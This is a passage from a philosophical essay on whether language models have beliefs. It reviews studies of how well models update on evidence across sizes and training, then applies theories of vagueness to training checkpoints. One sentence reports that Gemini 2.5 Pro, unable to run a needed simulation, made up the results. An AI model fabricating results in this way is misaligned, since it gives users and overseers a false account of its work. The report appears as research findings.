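| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 | 64.4% and 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 | 63.7% and 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 | 70.4% and 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 | 73.8% and 74.7% |
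| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 | 74.3% and 75.8% |

Across all models tested, the BCC correlated strongly with the logarithm of the number of parameters (r = 0.906). It rose with size within every family, except between the two largest GPT-2 models. Other factors also affect the BCC, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored higher than the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model.

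The Pythia models' BCC rose by 0.176 over nearly six doublings in size, or about 0.03 per doubling. If the rise was even, making a model 1% larger would add about 0.0004, far too little to notice. The sizes are too far apart to show that the rise was even, as with other measurements on model families.

The gradient was below 1 in every model, and below 0.5 in all ten models in the table. It does not always improve with size. In GPT-2, the largest model had a lower gradient than the smallest, although its BCC was higher.

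Part of the shortfall could come from the measurement. If the required updates are noisy, a fitted line will be too flat, even if the model responds correctly on average. The noise is probably worst for long pieces of evidence, because the likelihood of a text combines the probabilities of all its tokens. The evidence ranged from two words to more than thirty. Imran and colleagues found lower gradients for less probable evidence, which would fit this explanation, but they leave the cause open.

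### No clear trend during training

Imran and colleagues also followed four Pythia models through training. The BCC tended to rise as training progressed, but the trend was not statistically significant. The lack of significance is only weak evidence that the BCC did not change, because four models from one family may be too few to reveal a moderate trend.

BCC almost certainly rose at some point in training. An untrained network's responses to evidence should be close to random, so its BCC should be near zero, whereas the finished 12-billion-parameter model reached 0.681. Most of the rise may therefore have come early, followed by a long period with little change. This is plausible because, in Armeni and colleagues' experiment with repeated lists, the larger Pythia models learned to use earlier text within about 4 billion tokens, less than 2% of their training. Imran and colleagues did not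 test untrained networks, though they suggest doing so.

The smaller models could also have lost some of their gains during training. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy fell during part of training in most of the small Pythia models they studied, and a similar fall in the BCC would weaken any overall trend. Comparing models of different sizes avoids this problem because it uses only finished models. Those models may improve steadily with size even if each one acquired most of its skill in a short burst.

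### Correlation or error

According to Imran and colleagues, an earlier study, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), found no improvement with scale. It compared GPT-3.5 with the larger and more capable GPT-4, which did better on other kinds of consistency but no better on Bayes' theorem. Fluri and colleagues attributed this to the "reversal curse", in which models that have learned "A is B" tend not to learn "B is A". Imran and colleagues reply that the curse should have affected their own results too, and suspect that the earlier study found no improvement because it measured error instead of correlation.

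They illustrate the problem with an error measure of their own, the average squared difference between required and actual updates:

error = average of (required update − actual update)².

A model that gives every token the same probability has a perfect error of zero, because its required and actual updates are always zero. If a model became less decisive and all these updates halved, the error would fall to a quarter and the BCC would stay the same. A larger, more decisive model can therefore have a larger error even if its updates follow the evidence just as well.

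This is a reasonable hypothesis about GPT-4, but only that. The two studies also tested different models, and the correlation has the opposite weakness, since it ignores whether updates are the right size. If a believer should move by the right amount, and not just in proportion to it, then error matters too. By that standard, the rise in Pythia's gradient from 0.340 to 0.396 is modest progress.

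### Coins and film ratings

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tests larger models that have had chatbot training. It covers seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Here the correct answer comes from a known random process, and the evidence arrives piece by piece in a conversation.

In the simplest task, a model sees up to 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and has to predict the next one. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the Bayesian probability of heads after t flips with h heads is

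(1 + h) / (2 + t).

After 25 heads in 100 flips, the Bayesian estimate of the probability of heads, starting from a uniform prior, is 26/102, or about 0.25. All the models generally moved in the right direction, and the larger ones distinguished the coins more clearly. But the smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. Belief revision would therefore appear to improve with size if measured by direction, but might not if measured by error.

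The apparent overconfidence may also come from the prompt, which told the model to predict the next flip and to answer only A or B. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best prediction is always heads. A model that gives the letter for heads a probability of 0.99 may simply be answering the question well. This is an example of Keeling and Street's worry that the probability of a token need not be a credence.

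The format of the conversation also mattered. The smallest Qwen model's average error was 26.4 percentage points with one flip per message and 15.3 with ten, although the evidence was the same. Such differences shrank in larger models, so some of the improvement with size may come from following conversations better.

In another task, the model saw 50 ratings by an invented film fan. It had to work out which of four viewer types the fan belonged to and predict the fan's rating of a further film. The films had labels like "Item 14" instead of titles, so the model couldn't rely on general knowledge about films. The table shows the distance between the models' probabilities and the Bayesian ones, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 is no overlap.

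| Model | Distance for the viewer's type | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 45.4 | 53.0 |

As the Qwen models increased in size, there was a steady improvement in identifying the type and a steady decline in the accuracy of the predicted probabilities for the rating. Samanta and colleagues conclude that models can infer something about a user without reliably using it in their predictions. Stating the inferred type in the prompt helped some models modestly.

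Both trends could arise if the models increasingly put their probability on a single answer. As ratings accumulate, the Bayesian probabilities for the four types concentrate on one of them, but those for the next rating stay spread out because viewers of the same type still rate a film differently. A model that puts nearly all its probability on its best guess will therefore come closer to the Bayesian answer for types and move away from it for ratings. If this is what happened, the two columns reflect one change in the models rather than two separate capacities.

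### Working out the posterior

Some models can calculate the right answer. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented a world with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They gave each model the prior probabilities and the exact statistics of every experiment, then asked it for the posterior after each result. The models also chose which experiment to do next.

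Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models diverged strongly from Bayes' theorem after a few experiments. By the end, they gave the correct protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian who chose her own experiments did. Three of the models could reason before answering, and when they did, their posteriors were almost exact. The best of them, Gemma-4-31B, then identified the proteins as well as the ideal Bayesian did.

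In a harder version, no formula gave the likelihoods. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a computer simulation, but it could not run one and made up the results. When the researchers let it run Python code, its errors almost disappeared.

Filbry and colleagues compared models of different kinds and ages, so they can't show how this ability changes with model size. But their results complicate any attempt to say where in a series good updating begins, because the same network can be a poor Bayesian when it answers at once and an excellent one when it has time to calculate. An interpretationist could treat both as facts about one believer, who does better with more time. A representationalist would want to know whether the calculated number becomes the model's own credence, since a statistician can calculate the posterior that follows from a colleague's assumptions without believing it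 herself.

### Changes without good evidence

A rational believer also keeps a belief when there is no good reason to change it. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and on Pythia. The researchers put a short text before an unfinished sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". The text might be a false claim, "The capital of Germany is Munich", or an irrelevant word, "Calculator". They then measured how much the text raised the misleading word's raw score, which the model later converts into a probability.

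From the smallest Cerebras-GPT model to the largest, the pull of false claims fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the pull of random words rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Both trends roughly followed a power law,

pull = a · N^b,

where N is the number of parameters. For false claims b was −0.33, so each doubling in size reduced the pull by about 20%. For random words b was +0.22, and each doubling increased the pull by about 16%. The Pythia models showed the same opposite trends.

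A word's probability depends on the scores of other words as well as its own, so the change in the difference between the misleading word's score and the correct word's is more informative. For random words, this change grew from 0.73 in the smallest model to 2.18 in the largest. Reading "Calculator" therefore typically doubled the odds of "Calculator" against "Berlin" in the smallest model and multiplied them by nearly nine in the largest. Since "Calculator" presumably starts with a tiny probability, the models may still have answered correctly.

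A believer should not take the word "Calculator" as evidence about the capital of Germany, but someone predicting text has good reason to expect words to be repeated. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at reproducing patterns from their context and at suppressing claims that conflict with what they have learned. Suppressing such claims looks more like the behaviour of a believer than reproducing patterns does, and both tendencies increase smoothly with size.

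A model's own earlier answers are not fresh evidence either. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had a model answer the same multiple-choice question over and over, with its previous answers still in view. Let θₙ be its probabilities for the options after n answers. A coherent believer satisfies

E[θₙ₊ₖ | first n answers] = θₙ,

which means that she doesn't expect her confidence to move in any particular direction. If she expected to be 75% confident after ten more rounds, she should be 75% confident already.

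In Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the procedure started with five answers that the model had given independently. Kim and colleagues infer that the model has a coherent belief that it cannot access immediately. This is harder to accept given the results on a test of common sense, where the repeated procedure without those initial answers was right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the model answered just once. The settled state might therefore be an effect of the unusual prompt. The study covers only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and gives no evidence about scale.

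### Revision or conditional prediction?

Bayes' theorem by itself is not a rule about changing one's mind. It connects probabilities that someone holds at a single moment, including conditional ones, such as her probability of rain if dark clouds appear. Belief revision needs a further rule, conditionalisation. On learning x, the believer adopts her old conditional credence as her new credence:

P_new(c) = P_old(c | x).

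Before she looks out of the window, she can only make a conditional prediction. When she sees the clouds, she revises her belief and drops the condition.

A model's parameters don't change while it reads a prompt, so a sceptic can say that the model is just applying the same function to a different input and never turns a conditional belief into an unconditional one. This objection applies especially to the BCC, because the prior, the likelihood and the posterior come from separate runs of the model. None of these runs has access to the others, so no single run contains a change of belief. The coefficient measures how well the model's conditional predictions fit together.

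It isn't clear that a good predictor of text should score 1. A remark about social observers followed by one about Jane Austen is a different text from the same remarks in reverse, and writers may prefer one order. A model could then have coherent probabilities for texts and still violate Bayes' theorem if we treat both orders as expressing the same claims.

Hofweber and colleagues hold that Bayesian updating, as a norm for changing beliefs over time, does not yet apply to language models. People get evidence by observing the world or learning from others, but it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. Hofweber and colleagues also argue that models trained only to predict text generally have no beliefs. If that is true of the Pythia models, their rising BCC isn't an improvement in belief revision, because they have no beliefs to revise.

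The objection is weaker if the candidate believer is a chatbot in a conversation rather than the bare network. Evidence introduced in the conversation stays there and affects every later answer. For a dispositionalist, a lasting change in the system's tendencies to answer, infer and act could be a revision, even though no parameter has changed. A new conversation would bring back the old answers, but a person with severe amnesia who changes her mind about the weather at breakfast has still changed it, even if she forgets by lunch.

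Filbry and colleagues provide some support for locating beliefs in conversations. They asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that someone with those probabilities would consider fair but that would be certain to lose money overall. For example, a model that gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative should be willing to pay 1.10 for two bets that together return exactly 1. When each question came in a separate conversation, the researchers found Dutch books in more than half of the cases for almost every model and type of incoherence. When all the questions came in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. They suggest that separate conversations share no lasting representation. But copying or checking earlier answers might be enough to produce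 coherence within a conversation, so the result doesn't prove that each conversation has its own belief state.

Training makes lasting changes to the network, so a researcher might look for belief revision there. But Hofweber and colleagues regard fine-tuning and direct editing as changes that someone else makes to a model, not as its own rational response to evidence. They also report that in their related experiments, current methods of updating a model fell far short of an ideal Bayesian. Ordinary training also differs from Bayesian updating in the effect of repetition. Davidson and colleagues' models learned invented facts by going through the same statements repeatedly, but a Bayesian who remembers a report gains nothing from reading it again. And if every training update counted as a belief revision, the first update would count too, although the random network it changes has no beliefs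 to revise.

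## If the capacities appear gradually, is belief vague?

Several of the capacities that count towards belief seem to develop gradually, as far as widely spaced checkpoints can show. This implies that belief has no sharp starting point either only if we add a premise about what fixes the meaning of "belief", and philosophers of vagueness disagree about that premise.

### The argument from gradual change

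The argument runs as follows:

1. During training, the capacities relevant to belief improve gradually, and no single update stands out.
2. Whether a network has beliefs depends on these capacities.
3. Therefore no single update takes a network from having no beliefs to having some.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. If you heat a steel rod that is slightly shorter than a metre, it expands smoothly until it is slightly longer than a metre. Whether the rod is longer than one metre depends entirely on its length, yet "longer than one metre" has a sharp boundary.

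A boundary can also seem arbitrary without being vague. In an example from Fine (1975), *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, straw is loaded onto a camel until one more straw breaks its back. Nothing about this is vague, though for any particular number of straws it is tempting to say that if that many don't break the camel's back, one more won't either.

Smooth change even counts against tolerance. *Sorites without vagueness I*, a paper on the mathematics of classification, considers an unbroken range of cases that each receive exactly one verdict. If the verdicts are not all the same, at least one case must have others arbitrarily close to it that receive a different verdict. For the rod, that case is a length of exactly one metre. So if every network in an unbroken range either has beliefs or lacks them, and both kinds occur, some arbitrarily small differences matter.

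The argument from gradual change needs two more premises to reach its conclusion. The first is that nothing selects a particular level of the capacities as the minimum for belief, and the second is that there is no sharp boundary without such a selection. Convention makes the selection for "metre", and nature makes it for "gold". Gold is the element with 79 protons, though people used the word for thousands of years without knowing this.

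Neither convention nor any of the main accounts of belief sets a minimum for it, but it is harder to rule out that nature does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the example of a snake's tail, which seems to have no definite beginning until someone points out that the ribcage ends at a definite place. A representationalist might hope that research on the inner workings of models will reveal a similar boundary for belief. Epistemicists instead reject the additions because they think our use of the word "belief" does select a minimum, although nobody can tell where it lies.

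The argument is more likely to succeed if it concludes only that belief is vague in the minimal sense of seeming to lack a sharp boundary. Oms and Zardini distinguish this from really lacking one, and all sides can accept it as a description of vague words. Gradual change, together with our failure to find a cut-off, is good evidence that "has beliefs" at least seems to lack a sharp boundary. Theories of vagueness disagree about why vague words seem this way.

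They are easiest to compare on a single training run. Suppose Pythia-6.9B has no beliefs at the start of training and some after its last update, number 143,000. The sorites argument then needs only the tolerance premise, which is that if the network has no beliefs after some number of updates, it has none after one more. Update 20,000 will serve as the doubtful case.

### Epistemicism

An epistemicist thinks the tolerance premise is false and that some particular update, say number 31,416, gives the network its first beliefs. On this view, the network at update 20,000 either has beliefs or lacks them, but we can't find out which.

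Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of this view, explains our ignorance by a margin for error. Suppose that update 31,416 is the boundary and that a philosopher ascribes beliefs to the network immediately after it. She is right, but only by luck, because she would also have ascribed beliefs to it one update earlier, when it had none. She therefore doesn't know that the network has beliefs. She can know this about a network only if very similar networks have beliefs too. According to Yli-Vakkuri (2016), Williamson thinks that a borderline case is simply one where we face this special kind of obstacle to knowledge.

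The boundary depends on how people use the word. Domosławski (2022) examines a central part of the theory, semantic plasticity, which is the conjecture that even the tiniest changes in usage slightly shift a word's meaning. If English speakers had been a little more reluctant to say "believes", the boundary might have been at update 31,500. Nobody can survey all this usage, and nobody knows how it determines the boundary.

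Epistemicists can also explain why the tolerance premise is attractive. Suppose the boundary is equally likely to be at any of the 50,000 updates between update 10,000 and update 60,000. Then the claim that any given update makes no difference has a probability of 99.998%, even though the claim that none of them makes a difference has a probability of zero.

Wright (1995) argues in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* that epistemicists must explain our ignorance of the cut-offs and also give us a reason to believe that the cut-offs exist. Margins for error help only with the explanation. The usual reason given is that cut-offs let us keep classical logic and the principle that every statement is true or false. That is an advantage, but it doesn't show how usage could produce a boundary. If competent speakers are equally unwilling to say that the network at update 20,000 has beliefs and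 to say that it lacks them, their usage seems to favour neither answer.

Williamson replies that truth and falsity are not symmetrical, because a statement is false if nothing makes it true. So where usage is evenly balanced, "the network has beliefs" is false. But this result depends on which statement we start with, since the same argument applied to "the network lacks beliefs" would make that statement false, and the network would then have beliefs.

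Hartry Field raises a more intuitive difficulty when he denies that a rational man can fear that he has just passed the threshold of being old. It is similarly hard to imagine a researcher seriously worrying that the update she ran a second ago created a believer. An epistemicist can answer that if she bet, for each update, that it was not the threshold, she would be certain to lose one bet. But this assumes that one of the updates is the threshold, which is what Field doubts.

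### Watson's scattered boundary

Watson keeps the principle that every statement is true or false but gives up the sharp boundary. He imagines a wall that fades from black to white, printed entirely in black and white dots. In the grey region black dots lie next to white ones, but no line separates all the black dots from all the white ones. In the same way, the network might have beliefs at update 20,000, lack them at 20,001 and have them again at 20,002. Watson expects this scatter because he thinks meaning depends on use, and people apply vague words erratically in borderline cases.

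He also argues that our intuitions never supported strict tolerance. They support a generic claim, such as "speeds a tiny bit different from a fast one are still fast", which allows exceptions just as "dogs bark" does. This carries over easily to training, because networks one update apart will usually be alike. He also says that units like hairs and cents only approximate the smooth quantities we perceive or imagine, so we have no intuitions about single units. This argument doesn't carry over, because an update is the actual step by which the network changes, not a rough measurement of something smoother.

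Watson's proposal could explain why the network is a believer at update 20,000 and not at 20,001. It relies on an imagined jury of ideally competent speakers who know all the facts about the case and past usage. A statement is false if the jurors agree that it is false, and true otherwise. A deadlocked jury would therefore make "the network has beliefs" true, whereas Williamson's default makes it false. Watson's rule has the same weakness as Williamson's, because a jury deadlocked over "the network lacks beliefs" would make that statement true as well.

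Watson's picture also allows the network at update 20,000 to have beliefs while the one at 20,001 has none, even if the later network does at least as well on every relevant capacity. He accepts that a borderline man can be bald while another with slightly less hair is not. This is hard to accept for belief, because we looked at the capacities on the grounds that having more of them brings a network closer to having beliefs.

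### The continuous sorites

The puzzle also arises without discrete updates. Mixing the parameters of neighbouring networks, as described earlier, gives a continuous path from the random network, at position 0, to the finished one, at position 1. Let s be the furthest position such that every network before it lacks beliefs. A principle often attributed to Leibniz holds that what is true up to a limit is true at the limit, so the network at s lacks beliefs too. By tolerance, the networks slightly beyond s also lack beliefs. This contradicts the definition of s unless s = 1, so the finished network has no beliefs.

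Zach Weber and Mark Colyvan published a general version of this argument in 2010. Watson offers a simpler version that needs no principle about limits. A finite number of jumps, each too short to matter, leads from one end of the path to the other, however dense the path is.

The rod shows where such arguments fail when the predicate is precise. "Not longer than one metre" is true of every length up to and including one metre and false of any greater length, so tolerance fails at one metre. Rizza (2013), in *Deconstructing a topological sorites*, suggests that Weber and Colyvan's argument may even support the claim that sorites paradoxes cannot arise in this kind of continuous space. The continuous version therefore adds little to the case for the vagueness of belief, though it does rule out the objection that the paradox arises only because updates were chosen as the unit.

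### Supervaluationism

Fine describes vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. Our use of a vague word leaves some cases open, and its precisifications settle those cases differently. A statement is true if it is true on all complete precisifications, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

The truth probes that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B can illustrate this. Suppose that "has beliefs" had exactly three admissible precisifications, requiring probe AUCs of at least 0.65, 0.75 and 0.80 respectively. Nobody proposes this score as a test of belief.

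| Update | Probe AUC | At least 0.65 | At least 0.75 | At least 0.80 | "The network has beliefs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.648 | no | no | no | false |
| 10,000 | 0.667 | yes | no | no | neither |
| 20,000 | 0.754 | yes | yes | no | neither |
| 60,000 | 0.802 | yes | yes | yes | true |
| 80,000 | 0.799 | yes | yes | no | neither |
| 100,000 | 0.818 | yes | yes | yes | true |
| 130,000 | 0.783 | yes | yes | no | neither |
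| 143,000 | 0.831 | yes | yes | yes | true |

The tolerance premise is false on every precisification, and therefore false, because on each one some update raises the score from below the cut-off to at or above it. For the same reason, "some update turns a network without beliefs into one with beliefs" is true. But unless the score crosses all three cut-offs at once, no single update does this on every precisification. Fine thinks the premise seems true partly because the update that refutes it changes with the precisification, so we can never point to one.

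Supervaluationists can also preserve logical connections between borderline cases, which Fine calls penumbral connections. If a blob is on the border between pink and red, "it is pink" and "it is red" are each neither true nor false. But "it is pink and red" is false, because no way of sharpening the two words makes the blob both. Likewise, "the network has beliefs at update 10,000 but lacks them at update 20,000" is false on all three cut-offs, although each half is neither true nor false.

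The scores also show that the capacity does not always increase with training. With a cut-off of 0.80, the network has beliefs at update 60,000, loses them by 80,000, regains them by 100,000 and loses them again by 130,000. "Once the network has beliefs, it keeps them" is therefore neither true nor false. The drop from 0.802 to 0.799 is probably noise, but with a sharp cut-off it counts as the loss of all beliefs. Ordering the checkpoints by score would remove the reversals, but neighbouring checkpoints could then be tens of thousands of updates apart.

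Critics object that supervaluationists say some update makes the difference, then take it back by adding that there is no sharp threshold. Fine answers with an ambiguous sentence. If John went fishing, "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true whether "bank" means a river bank or a financial one, although neither half is true on both meanings. In the same way, it can be true that some update is the boundary, although there is no particular update of which this is true. Rosanna Keefe, another supervaluationist, grants that this is counterintuitive but accepts it because she thinks the theory is better overall than its rivals.

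It is harder to say which cut-offs are admissible. If the list of admissible cut-offs is exact, there is a new sharp line between clear believers and borderline ones, and in the table it separates scores of 0.802 and 0.799. Fine answers that vagueness has higher orders, so a case can be a borderline case of a borderline case. "Admissible" is then vague too, and it is unclear whether 0.82 belongs on the list. A critic can fairly reply that the theory explains the vagueness of "has beliefs" with another vague word. Fine later changed his mind about the foundations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 2020 he challenged the idea that there could be a borderline case at all.

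### Degrees of truth

Degree theorists hold that a statement can be partly true. They usually represent its degree of truth by a number from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). A degree of truth is different from a credence, because someone could be certain that "the network has beliefs" is exactly half true.

On a standard rule, due to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, the degree of "if A then B" is

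min(1, 1 − a + b),

where a and b are the degrees of A and B. Suppose that the degree of "the network has beliefs" rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the 143,000 updates. "If the network has no beliefs now, it has none after one more update" is then true to degree

1 − 1/143,000 ≈ 0.999993.

The tolerance premise is almost completely true, which explains its appeal. But each step of the argument can lower the degree of truth by up to 0.000007, and over the whole series these losses add up to 1. Some degree theorists reject the argument because its tolerance premise isn't completely true. Others, following Kenton Machina, reject it as invalid because they count an argument as valid only if its conclusion is at least as true as its least true premise.

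The main objection to degrees of truth concerns sentences with several parts. The usual rule gives "A and B" the degree of whichever part is less true. If "the network has beliefs" is half true, then so is "the network has beliefs and it doesn't", which sounds completely false. Fine made this point with a blob on the border between pink and red. Smith (2017), in *Undead argument*, notes that others have rebutted versions of the objection several times, and tries to answer it for good by defending degree theories against the charge that they conflict with ordinary usage. Dorothy Edgington avoids the problem by combining degrees of truth the way probabilities combine, so a contradiction always gets 0.

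### Which score gives the degree?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that degree theorists need to justify the particular numbers they assign. Researchers have many numbers to choose from for a language model, but the dispute over emergent abilities showed that the same answers can produce a gradual or a steep curve, depending on the scoring method.

A degree theorist could convert the probe's AUC into a degree of belief by setting chance at 0 and the finished model at 1:

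d = (AUC − 0.5) / (0.831 − 0.5).

She could just as well use d¹⁰, which rises steeply near the end, like an all-or-nothing score for ten connected answers. Or she could ignore the probe and divide the model's memorisation score by its final value of 0.875.

| Update | d | d¹⁰ | Relative memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.63 |
| 20,000 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.88 |

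At update 20,000, "the network has beliefs" is mostly true on the first scale and almost completely false on the second, although both use the same probe score. The steeper scale is not obviously worse, since a belief involves many answers that fit together.

Łukasiewicz's rule subtracts one degree from another, so it depends on the sizes of the differences as well as the order. It therefore wouldn't be enough for her to reply that d and d¹⁰ always agree about which of two checkpoints is closer to having beliefs. The order is also unsettled, because memorisation rose while the AUC fell between updates 120,000 and 130,000. The encyclopedia describes a similar problem with colour, where two reddish patches may differ in hue and brightness so that neither is simply redder.

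The degree theorist's solution to the paradox can still work on a different scale. Raising the degrees to the tenth power magnifies the difference between any two of them by a factor of at most 10, so a gap of 0.000007 between neighbours grows to no more than 0.00007. Each step of the argument is still almost completely true on this steeper scale. She can therefore explain why tolerance is tempting without knowing which scale is right, provided that the scale has no jumps. But she can't treat 0.77 as a fact about how far the network has got towards belief.

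She could also stop looking for a single correct scale. In earlier work, Smith proposed a theory that combines degrees with the supervaluationists' idea of many acceptable interpretations. On such a view, d and d¹⁰ might both be acceptable, and the theory would imply only what holds on every acceptable scale. This fits Schwitzgebel's in-between believing fairly well, since he can say that a case lies in between without giving it an exact number.

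### Contextualism

Contextualists think that what counts as having beliefs depends on the conversation. A researcher asking why the network at update 20,000 keeps putting Bern in Austria may truly say that it believes Bern is there, while a philosopher comparing the same network with an adult human may truly say that it has no beliefs.

Diana Raffman applied the idea to the forced march. Suppose the philosopher on the march switches from "no beliefs" to "beliefs" at update 25,001. According to Raffman, the switch also changes how the philosopher is disposed to judge the networks just before it. If asked again about the network at update 25,000, she would now say that it has beliefs too. So she never gives neighbouring networks different verdicts in the same context, and she never notices a boundary. On this account, the tolerance premise is false, but we confuse it with the true claim that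 two neighbours get the same verdict when we consider them together.

One objection is that this explains how a speaker behaves, whereas the original argument has no premise about speakers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the partial reply that neighbours in a sorites series must differ only slightly, and that what counts as slight is partly a matter of psychology. That reply is less persuasive for training, because a computer can measure the difference between two networks exactly.

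Jason Stanley raises a linguistic objection with the sentence "If the first network lacks beliefs, then the second does too, and if the second does, then the third does". The phrase "lacks beliefs" occurs only once, so it seems that its meaning cannot change along the way. Raffman replies that such shifts do happen, as in "That elephant is big, and so is that flea".

Watson points out that the puzzle remains even if the context never changes. A jury of ideal speakers in a fixed context would still struggle to agree on which update made the difference. Raffman's later theory, from 2014, accounts for this by allowing speakers in a single context to switch from "no beliefs" to "beliefs" at any of several updates. None of these updates is a boundary, because a speaker who switched at another one would make no mistake. The tolerance premise is false on each permissible way of using the word, since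 each has a last network without beliefs.

### Nihilism

In 1979, Peter Unger defended the more radical view that words like "heap" and "bald" apply to nothing. A nihilist of this kind accepts the tolerance premise and the conclusion but rejects the assumption that the finished network has beliefs. On this view, the network has no beliefs at update 20,000 or at update 143,000.

Braun and Sider (2007) defend a milder version in *Vague, So Untrue*. They think that a vague word has many equally good candidate meanings, and that a sentence needs a single meaning to be true or false. On their view, "The network has beliefs" is therefore neither true nor false at any update, including the first and the last, and the tolerance premise isn't true either.

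One objection is that this makes "snow is white" untrue as well. Braun and Sider accept this consequence but reply that speakers usually ignore vagueness, and that doing so is harmless. A sentence need only be approximately true, meaning true on all its legitimate candidate meanings. If the three cut-offs in the table gave the candidate meanings, "the network has beliefs" would be approximately true at update 143,000 and approximately false at update 5,000. At update 20,000 it would be neither, so a careful speaker would avoid both the sentence and its negation.

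These verdicts match the supervaluationist's, except that Braun and Sider don't call approximate truth "truth". Neither version of nihilism gives a special reason to doubt that language models have beliefs. Anyone who used either version to deny that models have beliefs would also have to deny that people do, since "has beliefs" is the same vague predicate in both cases.

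## If some capacities appear suddenly, does belief have a sharp boundary?

Belief could have a sharp boundary even if a network changed smoothly, and a sudden change might supply one. If a network reorganised itself at a single point in training, belief could begin there, even if no speaker had ever thought to draw a line at that point. Whether belief would begin there depends on how words get their meanings.

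### Boundaries that nature provides

Hilary Putnam explained how a word can have a boundary that its users don't know about. In his thought experiment, a distant planet has a liquid that looks, tastes and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Putnam argued that this liquid isn't water, and that it wasn't water in 1750 either, when no chemist could have told the two apart. Speakers use "water" for whatever is the same kind of stuff as the samples around them, and what counts as the same kind depends on facts about nature that they may not know. Philosophers call a category with this sort of boundary a natural kind.

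"Belief" might work the same way. Its samples would be the believers we already know, mostly other people, and the word would apply to anything with the same underlying organisation. If language models acquire that organisation suddenly, scientists could discover when belief begins, much as chemists discovered what gold is.

David Lewis developed a more general view, on which a word means whichever candidate best combines fit with what speakers say and eligibility. Eligibility is roughly how natural a category the candidate is. For example, "green until 2050 and blue afterwards" fits everything people have said so far using the word "green", but plain green is a far more natural category, so on Lewis's view the word means plain green.

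Suppose speakers would deny beliefs to a network before update 10,000, ascribe them after update 60,000, and have no settled view in between. The 50,000 possible cut-offs in that range then fit usage about equally well, and if the network changes smoothly, none is more eligible than its neighbours. But if the network reorganises itself at update 31,416, that cut-off is much more eligible than the others, and on Lewis's view it is where belief begins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, epistemicists make a similar point when critics ask how loose usage could fix a sharp line. If some boundaries are more eligible than others, usage doesn't have to fix the line by itself.

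### Sudden reorganisation in real networks

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports roughly the kind of change this argument needs. In all five random seeds, several measures of the models' output changed during the same stretch of training. The average length of correctly written words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, the number of distinct incorrect words rose and then collapsed, and two statistical measures changed sharply. The loss fell smoothly throughout. One badly chosen score can create a jump, but it is harder to see how several continuous measures could all do so at once. Still, these small models were only learning to form words from letters.

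*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a change in a larger model. It uses two numbers to describe how a network represents a document at each layer. The first measures how far the document's average representation lies from those of other documents, relative to the spread inside the document. The second measures how many directions the representations inside the document vary in. In eight trained models, these numbers settled in the same small region within the first few layers, but in most of 156 networks with random parameters, they drifted away from it.

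Song and colleagues then followed Pythia-1.4B through 19 checkpoints. Between updates 256 and 512, the share of its deeper layers' states inside this region rose from almost zero to a large majority. Part of this rise could come from drawing a border around the region, since a small movement across a border counts as a complete change. But a second measure has no such border. Let x be the position at layer t and v the step that led to it. The next step is

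vₜ₊₁ = αvₜ + F(xₜ) + ηₜ,

where F depends only on the position, η is noise, and α shows how much of one step carries over into the next. In the random networks α was about 0.29, and in the trained models it was about 0. In Pythia-1.4B it dropped to near 0 in the same interval, between updates 256 and 512. A third measure, of whether documents' paths through the layers converge, became positive without a comparable jump.

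This may well be a natural division among networks, but it comes too early to be the start of belief. When Ravfogel and colleagues tested Pythia-6.9B after 512 updates, it scored 0.000 at completing facts, and their truth probe did no better than chance. The two models differ in size, so the timing may not match exactly. But if belief began at around update 400, a network that can't yet correctly complete a sentence about what language someone speaks would probably count as a believer. A natural kind can justify rejecting some of what speakers say, as when biologists decided that whales aren't fish, but on Lewis's view it can't justify rejecting nearly all of it.

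### Does "belief" name a natural kind?

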